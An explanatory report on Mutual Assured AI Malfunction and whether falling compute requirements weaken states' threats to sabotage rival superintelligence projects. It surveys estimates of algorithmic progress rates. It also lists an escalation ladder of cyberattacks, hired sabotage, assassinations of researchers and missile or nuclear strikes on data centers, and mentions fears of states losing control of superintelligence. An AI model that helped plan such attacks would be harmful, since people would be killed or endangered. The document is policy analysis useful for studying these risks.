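# How algorithmic efficiency gains erode deterrence by denial of compute

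## What is deterrence by denial of compute, and why might efficiency gains weaken it?

Deterrence by denial of compute is a strategy one state uses to try to stop another from building extremely powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Compute is the computing work used to make and run AI models, or the hardware that does this work. The most capable models need large data centers full of specialized chips. If a state can destroy those chips or keep a rival from getting them, it can threaten to make the rival's AI project fail, and a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

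The threat weakens as dangerous projects need less hardware, and researchers keep reducing that need by finding better ways to train models. A project that has lost most of its chips might then recover using the rest, or move to a site too small for foreign intelligence services to notice.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means discouraging someone, usually a state, from an unwanted action. *Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) describes two classic forms. Deterrence by denial makes the action infeasible or unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties that reach beyond the action itself, such as sanctions or nuclear escalation. Most classic studies rate denial as more reliable, because an aggressor can see the troops but may doubt that the defender would carry out a damaging punishment.

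Punishment can hurt a government even when that government gets what it wanted, but deterrence by denial relies only on the prospect of failure. Its strength therefore depends on how likely the failure is and how long it would last.

Denial of compute is an unusual form of deterrence by denial. Troops on a border can deter an invasion just by being there, but to deny a rival compute, a state has to attack the rival's property or interfere with its trade. A missile strike, for example, would hurt the country it landed on whether or not it stopped the AI project. Real threats of this sort therefore involve some punishment, but they are called denial because their purpose is to make the project fail.

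### Why compute is the target

Developers train a modern AI model with a program that runs through vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output improves. They usually measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. Large runs take so many that developers have to spread them across a cluster, a group of thousands of chips connected closely enough to work on one model at once. Running the model after training, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

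Running a single copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that one copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Running thousands of copies at once, like training, requires large data centers. Denial can target either training or running models at that scale, because the project that rivals fear most would use thousands of copies to do the work of a research staff.

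An AI project needs compute, data, algorithms (the training methods, written as code) and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons why compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Outsiders can detect large clusters because they need big buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of power. In 2024, a cluster of 20,000 leading chips drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips are easy to count, and engineers can state their speed in plain units. Finally, a few firms dominate several steps of chip production, so a government can interrupt the supply at a handful of points.

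Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control than compute. Anyone who has a copy can easily make another, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. If a data center is bombed, its staff still know the training methods and have them on their laptops, and a copy of a finished model may survive on a drive somewhere else.

Detection is limited even for hardware. A data center may be underground or inside an industrial plant, and satellite images of a known one do not show what its chips are computing.

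### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for using this vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their plan concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that a state with sole control of ASI might develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, even those with nuclear weapons. A state that lost control of its ASI would endanger everyone. Other states therefore have reason to stop such a project before it finishes, and the plan calls for them to say in advance that they will and to prepare the means. If each side knows that the other will sabotage a bid for ASI, neither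 has much to gain from making one.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while under MAIM states disrupt a project as soon as they see it as an imminent threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains this difference. The clearest trigger it gives is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI with full autonomy. According to the paper, most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to ASI at months to years, which would give a rival time to act.

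The means form a ladder. It begins with espionage, which Hendrycks and Khoja think well-resourced states can manage, given how lax security is at most AI companies. Covert operations that spoil training runs come next, and then physical attacks on the facilities. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, fills in the rungs above espionage, drawing partly on the original proposal:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centers
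- deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centers and the power grid
- nuclear weapons, either against AI infrastructure directly or set off high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent

In Delaney's example, China is the attacker and the United States the target, and the chance that China would escalate drops sharply with each rung. Delaney counts the attacks as effective only if they delay American AI development by at least six months. Multiplying three guesses gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence: 70 percent that China would expect an American monopoly on ASI to leave it nearly powerless, 60 percent that it would then attack effectively, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. These are one analyst's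 numbers and shouldn't be relied on heavily. The six-month threshold is more useful because it makes clear that the practical effect of denial is delay.

For the threat to work, the target must be unable to hide or shield its project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is true today because leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. They add that a project would lose much of its competitive edge by protecting them. Most of this argument depends on size, so it would be much weaker for a project that needed a hundredth of the hardware.

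### Striking compute and starving a rival of it

Besides striking the chips a rival already has, a state can stop new ones from arriving. The United States has tried this against China since October 2022, when it banned selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI and restricted exports of the equipment for making them. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

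Mallory's *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* distinguishes prevention from preemption. Prevention uses an existing advantage to deprive an adversary of a capability before the threat is imminent, while preemption acts against an attack that seems imminent. Export controls are mostly prevention, and a strike on a cluster in the middle of an intelligence recursion would be closer to preemption. Mallory classifies both prevention and preemption as control because they take choices away from an adversary, whereas deterrence influences what the adversary chooses. They serve as deterrence when a state holds them in reserve and lets its rival know it.

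Better training methods matter both to a project cut off from new chips and to one whose cluster has been attacked, but they matter more to the first. It keeps its old chips, and better methods are one of the few ways to get more out of them. The second can buy replacements as well as improve its methods, if anyone will sell them. If a state wrecked a rival's cluster and then blocked new chips, the rival would depend almost entirely on better methods.

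### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write performance as a function of the compute budget, *p* = *f*(*b*). As algorithms improve, *f* changes so that the same *b* gives a higher *p* the next year. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Hardware also gets cheaper over time, but that helps only a project that can buy it, while better methods let a project get more from the chips it still has.

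A convenient way to express the gain is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gained since a reference date

Suppose a cluster needs 100 days to train a model, and researchers then find a way to get the same result with half the FLOP, an efficiency gain of 2. The same chips now do twice the effective work, so they can train the model in 50 days, or half of them can train it in 100.

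Now suppose an attack had destroyed half of the cluster just before the discovery. The discovery would return the project to the effective compute it had before the attack, which is half of what it would have had with all its chips. That may be enough if the project is trying to reach a fixed goal. But if it is trying to stay ahead of a rival that kept all its chips and learned the same method, the attack has still halved its effective compute relative to the rival's.

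Pilz and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the largest projects also advance and tend to reach new capabilities first. The access effect should worry a state that relies on denial, because it makes small surviving or hidden clusters more useful. The performance effect partly offsets this, at least for a state that has large clusters of its own.

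### The erosion argument

The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney raised the problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of the MAIM proposal. They observe that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. They add that decentralized training and work on algorithms depend less and less on any central site, leaving less for a strike to hit, and that a determined military project might go underground. They use "deterrence by denial" for the reverse case, in which the threatened state makes its AI project so hard to disrupt that nobody bothers to attack it. They mention algorithms in only part of a sentence, give no numbers, and leave open whether attacks would succeed.

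Supporters of MAIM anticipated this problem. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a commenter who speaks of the MAIM paper as joint work ("we discuss") lists AI that needs less compute, or less centralized compute, among the changes states should prepare for. The commenter argues that states should then work to keep each other's projects vulnerable, possibly by agreeing to centralize their compute anyway. The commenter does not think the reliability of attacks is a serious problem for now, because security is so poor and there are so few leading data centers. Delaney also notes the counterargument that compute is now very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether efficiency gains weaken deterrence than about how much and how soon.

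Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Hardly anyone disputes the direction. The rate is harder to pin down, and so is whether a rate measured on capabilities that models already have tells us much about ASI, which nobody has built.

2. A project that has lost its compute still gets the benefit of better methods. It may not get all of it, if some methods pay off mainly in very large training runs. It may also find fewer methods of its own, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

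3. Those methods either shorten the setback or let the project train in hiding. How much they shorten it depends on what share of the chips survives and how quickly new ones arrive. Hiding depends on how small a cluster could train a dangerous model, and on how small a cluster foreign intelligence can find. Past attempts to deny a rival some technology are a check on both.

4. A government that expects a shorter setback, or a good chance of hiding, is harder to deter. This is a claim about how leaders weigh a delay, and falling compute requirements alone cannot establish it. A delay of a few months might mean little to a project with no close competitor and a great deal to one that is barely ahead.

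If all four hold, denial of compute deters less as methods improve, unless the states that rely on it find a way to restore its effect. The argument challenges an assumption that *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies in an older scheme for an international agreement backed by airstrikes on rogue data centers. The scheme assumes that outsiders can monitor for a certain level of AI progress and intervene at that point, and that intervening will forestall smarter-than-human AI. Each gain in efficiency reduces the amount of hardware needed to reach that level.

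Efficiency gains may not weaken the threat quickly enough to matter. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for "some years", until states can move to arrangements they can verify. The threat would serve that purpose if it lost half its force over twenty years, but probably not if it did so in eighteen months.

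## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

By nearly every estimate, the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls severalfold each year, but central estimates of the rate range from about 3× a year to about 60×. The difference matters a great deal to a state that relies on denial. A rival could match a two-year-old training run with a ninth of the original compute if the rate is 3×, or with less than a three-thousandth if it is 60×.

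The disagreement comes partly from thin data and partly from researchers using "algorithmic progress" to mean two different rates, both of which matter for denial.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If one company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and another matches it a year later with 10^24, the catch-up rate for that year is 10×. The frontier rate is the factor by which better methods multiply effective compute each year for projects pursuing a capability nobody has reached.

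Researchers can observe catch-up directly if they know how much compute each model took. The frontier rate depends on how much compute last year's methods would have needed to produce this year's best model. Companies don't train enormous models with outdated methods, so researchers have to infer that amount from how performance grows with compute.

Catch-up is probably faster, because a follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability (distillation). It also knows that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how the leader got there. The first model to reach a capability may also have used more compute than necessary because its developer made up for mediocre methods with extra chips. On the other hand, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better methods may be worth more there than they are to followers.

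The two questions can have quite different answers even in the same dataset. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects. For the best models, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Methods shared by the whole field improved 7.5-fold over the period, or about 3.5× a year. This figure excludes each company's private methods, so it is only a rough guide to the frontier rate.

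The compute needed to catch up to a given capability fell faster. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest training run that reached a low fixed score, 15 percent after a correction for guessing. Among major developers, that run shrank 50-fold, or at least 6× a year. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold.

Which rate matters depends on the project's goal. A project that has lost its cluster and wants to rebuild a model it already had, or copy a rival's, benefits from the catch-up rate. A project trying to be first to ASI benefits only from the frontier rate.

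### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The direct way to measure catch-up is to pick a test score, list the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The catch-up rate for that score is the slope of a straight line fitted to these models' training compute, on a base-10 log scale, against release date.

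MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It uses training compute estimates from the research group Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

A score of 20 makes a good worked example, because eight models set records there, more than at any other level. OpenAI's GPT-4 came first, in March 2023, with a score of 21.5. The last record came in July 2025, 2.33 years later. The fitted line falls by 0.934 powers of ten a year, which gives:

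- a yearly factor of 10^0.934, or about 8.6
- a fall over the whole period of 10^(0.934 × 2.33), or about 150-fold
- a halving time of 0.301 ÷ 0.934 = 0.32 years, or just under four months

GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A line that began exactly there would end near 1.3 × 10^23.

Scher obtained slopes for twelve score levels in this way. The rates ranged from 2× a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at a score of 45, with a median of 16×. Scher also took a weighted mean, using subjective weights that favored the better-supported levels, and got 57×, rounded up to 60× in the title.

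The gap between the median and the mean comes largely from the level at 45. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later, apparently with far less compute, but a week is too short for training methods to improve that much. Without this level, the mean with the same weights is about 25×. The median is therefore the safer summary, although the twelve levels are not independent, since four of the lines start with GPT-4.

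As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it, and took about 11 times less compute to train. That is about a 46-fold reduction per year, though Alibaba used distillation for Qwen 3.

Scher was also cautious about the calculation and, after weighing it against earlier work, expected a catch-up rate of about 20× over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

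### Shah's objection and a dated forecast

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. Many people in the field believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. Catching up with such models is easier than catching up with the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Shah wanted a separate figure for each case. Shah also doubted any method that could give 1.15× a year for one score level and more than 19,000× for another, as one version of the analysis did.

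When Scher repeated the calculation without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The line at a score of 45 remained extremely steep even without Grok 3. Shah accepted that the claim about the two models had been wrong, but still thought the method overstated catch-up. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also score higher because they "reason" at length before they answer, which uses extra inference compute that the training figures exclude.

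Scher accepted the first two points as real limitations. On reasoning, Scher replied that the estimate should capture gains from a better kind of training, but granted that some of the gain might come from swapping training compute for inference compute. By the end, both thought 3× a year was too low for catch-up.

They also made forecasts that someone could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Each of them predicted the smallest training run that would reach a score of 65 by the same date in 2026:

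| | Central forecast | Implied yearly rate | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13× | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 (about 4× to 60×) |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20× | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 (2× to 200×) |

The date has passed, and apparently no one has published an assessment of either forecast. Assessing them would require a model with a credible compute figure and a score comparable with the 2025 index, and Scher had expected the index's mix of benchmarks to change.

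The forecasts are still informative, because two people who disagreed about the method ended up less than a factor of two apart. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, since Shah took Scher's data at face value and expected the measured fall to exaggerate the true rate.

### Fitting a statistical model

The other approach pools data from all the models. Researchers assume a mathematical relationship between capability, training compute and time, fit it to the data, and estimate how much of the improvement compute does not explain.

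The figure that most later work repeats comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of roughly 2 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites that range.

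The figure is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and stops before the first reasoning models. It is also less certain than it once looked. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's lead author, Anson Ho, reports a 95 percent interval of 1.5× to 64× based on updated data.

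A newer model comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Shah co-wrote. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute in FLOP, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*).

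Finding *k* required models that differ in compute but not in methods. Three such families were available, all versions of Meta's Llama, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Since 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e*^1.77, or about 6, each year.

Because *k* appears in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The estimate is 4× a year from the Llama 2 family alone and 20× from Llama 3.1. Allowing for uncertainty in each family, the estimates span 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whatever their size, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. The 6× figure is closer to a frontier rate and the 9× figure is closer to a catch-up rate, which should be higher.

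They also tried other methods on the same data:

- Lines through the cheapest models gave a median of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×.
- A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20×, with a 95 percent interval of 7× to 40×.
- Estimating *k* from every model with a known training compute gave 2.7× for the most capable models and 3.5× for those with the best methods.

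The last of these estimates is probably too low. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by time horizons rather than benchmark scores. A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year. The paper estimates that the horizon grows roughly as the 0.45 power of effective compute, which implies that effective compute grew about 14× a year. Growth in training compute accounts for about 4× of that, leaving 3.5× for better methods, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9× to 37×.

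This estimate usefully includes gains from post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Its weakness is that the 0.45 comes from just two model families.

### Weak points in the data

All these estimates rest on few data points. Each of Scher's lines passes through two to eight models, and the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate depends on three families of four models.

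The statistical approaches also attribute to better methods any capability gain that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of economic growth left over after they account for inputs. Any error in the figures for compute or capability therefore distorts the estimate of how much methods improved. The usual model also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, although some improvements help mainly in large training runs.

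Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, and leaving their models out can distort the estimated trend. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher left it out for lack of a good compute estimate. Including it might have made the decline in compute at that level less steep.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to pull the trend line down, because a model whose compute is underestimated can set a false record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the analysis. An early version of Scher's calculation gave about 200× a year, before Scher found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

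Something similar happens even with perfect data. After allowing for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With such wide variation, the least compute known to reach a given capability will keep falling simply because companies release more models. This may partly explain why adding small developers turned a 50-fold fall into an 8,000-fold one.

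The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. In the Epoch AI review, Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as little as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

If developers tune their models to particular tests, scores rise faster than real ability. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report publicly with benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the publicized benchmarks, while the frontier normally advances 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it is equivalent to about doubling training compute, which could noticeably inflate a rate measured over a few months but matters less over several years.

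Developers publish very little about how much compute they use for post-training. Scher's figures mostly exclude it, on the assumption that it was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models. That assumption is wrong for some, such as xAI's Grok 4, and the error will grow as developers use more compute to teach models to reason. Omitting post-training compute while counting the resulting gains makes new models appear to have needed less compute than they did.

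Estimates of post-training gains are rough. One Epoch AI analysis found that early reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about 10× more compute on some math and science benchmarks. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year, without explaining it.

### What the estimates add up to

After reviewing most of this evidence, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. Ho presents this as a personal judgment that could easily change.

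A rate of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. That is a reason for caution, because the two designs are not radically different. Ho suspects that better training data account for most of the gain. The rate would be the same in that case, because algorithmic efficiency includes gains from data, but a project would need the data as well as the code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on a general knowledge test. Comparing those two models suggests a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

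| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | the same data | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
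| Scher, 2025, median | cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 30,000× across score levels |
| Scher, 2025, weighted mean | the same data | 57× | as above |
| Scher, 2025, forecast | personal judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | personal judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Work from the second half of 2026 has added little on training efficiency. In August, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gave a range of 3× to 60×, taken from Scher and from Ho's work. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its research on the subject, includes a September analysis of GPT-6 Astra but no newer estimate of training efficiency. The measurements therefore stop in 2025. If AI systems have since sped up algorithmic research, the current rate could be higher than any of them.

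The newest figures are for the price of inference. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. This is not a catch-up rate for training, because prices also fall when chips improve, when sellers compete, and when developers spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes. It found that prices fell 5× to 10× a year and attributed about 3× of that to better algorithms. For denial, cheaper inference matters mainly because it lets a project run more copies of a model on whatever chips it has left.

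### A working range

A reasonable working range for the catch-up rate is 3× to 60× a year, with a central value of 10×. The low end matches the older statistical work. The high end is Scher's weighted mean, which probably overstates the typical rate. The central value is Ho's best guess, and it is close to the medians from both attempts to fit trend lines to the models that used the least compute for their capability.

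A frontier rate of 3× to 10× is more plausible, and the lower half of that range has more support. The estimates that come closest to measuring the frontier rate are 3.5× and 6×.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months and falls a hundredfold in just over four years. At 10× a year, it halves in under four months and falls a hundredfold in two years. At 60×, it halves every two months and falls a hundredfold in less than fourteen months.

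## Do small projects gain as much from better methods as large ones?

Small projects probably gain less from better methods than large ones do, although the difference looks modest for a project that loses most but not all of a very large cluster. Some of the most important methods save proportionally more compute in bigger training runs. Better training data seem to help small runs at least as much as large ones. Distillation can help a small project enormously, but only to reach capabilities that an existing model already has.

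Many of the yearly rates in the previous section describe developers whose training runs were growing about fourfold a year. A project that has just lost nine-tenths of its chips may not improve as quickly.

### When a better method helps large runs more

Training methods can be compared on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase. Each method is a rising line, since more compute brings more capability. A better method's line is further to the left, because it reaches each capability with less compute. The horizontal gap between the two lines is the efficiency gain.

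If the lines are parallel, the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. A method that halves the compute for a run of 10^18 FLOP also halves it for a run of 10^26. If the new line is steeper, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, which saves a larger fraction in larger runs. It might save half the compute in a small run and 95 percent in a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express this as a formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C* / *f*(*C*), where *f* is constant if the new method is scale-independent and changes with *C* if it is scale-dependent.

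### Two changes behind most of the measured gains

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions had produced the efficiency gains that others had measured. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a very small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which dates from 2017. Theirs had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The individual gains were small:

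- 1.9× from a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters
- 1.9× from a better way of keeping the signals inside the network in a stable range
- 1.4× from a better way of encoding the order of words
- 1.2× from a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input
- less than 1.05× from newer schedules for how fast the model learns

The efficiency gains from individual components also didn't multiply. Reverting four components separately implied a combined loss of 3.4×, but when the researchers reverted them together, the loss was 1.3×. Older components apparently work better with one another than in a modern model. The modern and older Transformers also improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so these gains didn't appear to depend on scale.

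The result was very different when they compared the Transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer had a clearly steeper line, and was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

The other large change was in how developers divide their compute between a bigger model and more training data. Guidance from 2020 favored bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that developers should increase the two equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change mathematically instead of testing it. The AI research organization Forethought analyzed their paper in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. According to that analysis, the two methods are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP, and the newer one is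 about ten times as efficient at the largest scales in the study.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these lines to the largest runs of each year and estimate a total gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla rebalancing for nearly 10×. Together, these two changes make up 91 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and all other changes combined contribute only about 2.5×.

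Steady measured progress need not come from a steady supply of inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then did nothing but train bigger models for seven years. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold as the models grew, the usual method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

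A project that couldn't increase its training compute would have missed most of this gain. Forethought reports that the 21,400× efficiency gain falls to 155× if training runs stay at 10^18 FLOP throughout. Over eight years, that is 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. Most of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers, which any project today has already made.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

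The measurements at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would exceed 10,000× at 10^23 FLOP, but this extrapolation is very sensitive to small differences in the growth rate. Forethought places the second measurement at 28× and roughly 10^17 FLOP, which implies that the advantage grows only 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase and would reach about 3,000× at 10^23 FLOP.

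Epoch AI points out in its February 2026 review that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs. The estimate therefore extends the Transformer line by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM line by six. A line that is straight at tiny scales may well bend at larger ones.

Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. They mention an older training procedure that people long considered far worse than its successor, until a study found settings that made the difference very small.

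Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than the paper estimates. The paper treats mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute, which would make this another method that favors large runs.

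The evidence that scale-dependent improvements exist is thus much stronger than the evidence for their size. The 6.3× and 26× figures are measurements, but the figures in the thousands are extrapolations and deserve far less confidence.

### Testing methods on two small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether hardware limits would stop progress. They sorted methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They then tried several methods on nanoGPT, a small open copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, in two versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

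Every run lasted 50,000 training steps. To calculate the efficiency gain, the researchers divided the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached it, they compared the two models' step counts at the modified model's best loss.

| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
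|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three above combined | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

(FlashAttention mainly saves time, by moving data around the chip more efficiently, so a count of training steps misses most of its benefit.)

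Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but not stop it, because some methods work even in tiny models. That seems right, but their larger claim, that the most valuable methods tend to need a lot of compute, rests mostly on published results. They use these results to estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the Transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts, compared with about 1.7× each for layer normalization and rotary encoding.

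The experiments are weak evidence about scale. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the researchers stopped training well before either had finished improving. The combined gain from the "independent" methods also fell by almost half in the larger model, so those methods may really favor small runs.

The results for the two "dependent" methods are also inconsistent. Both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size, which should mean a gain above 1, yet the paper reports 0.93× and 0.96×. If the losses are right, these methods already outperformed the baseline at 110 million parameters, and the pattern Sanderson and colleagues expected is stronger than they report.

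### Better data

Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain why small models have improved as quickly as Mertens and colleagues found. They also don't explain Epoch AI's observation that capabilities kept improving in the year before its review without much growth in training compute.

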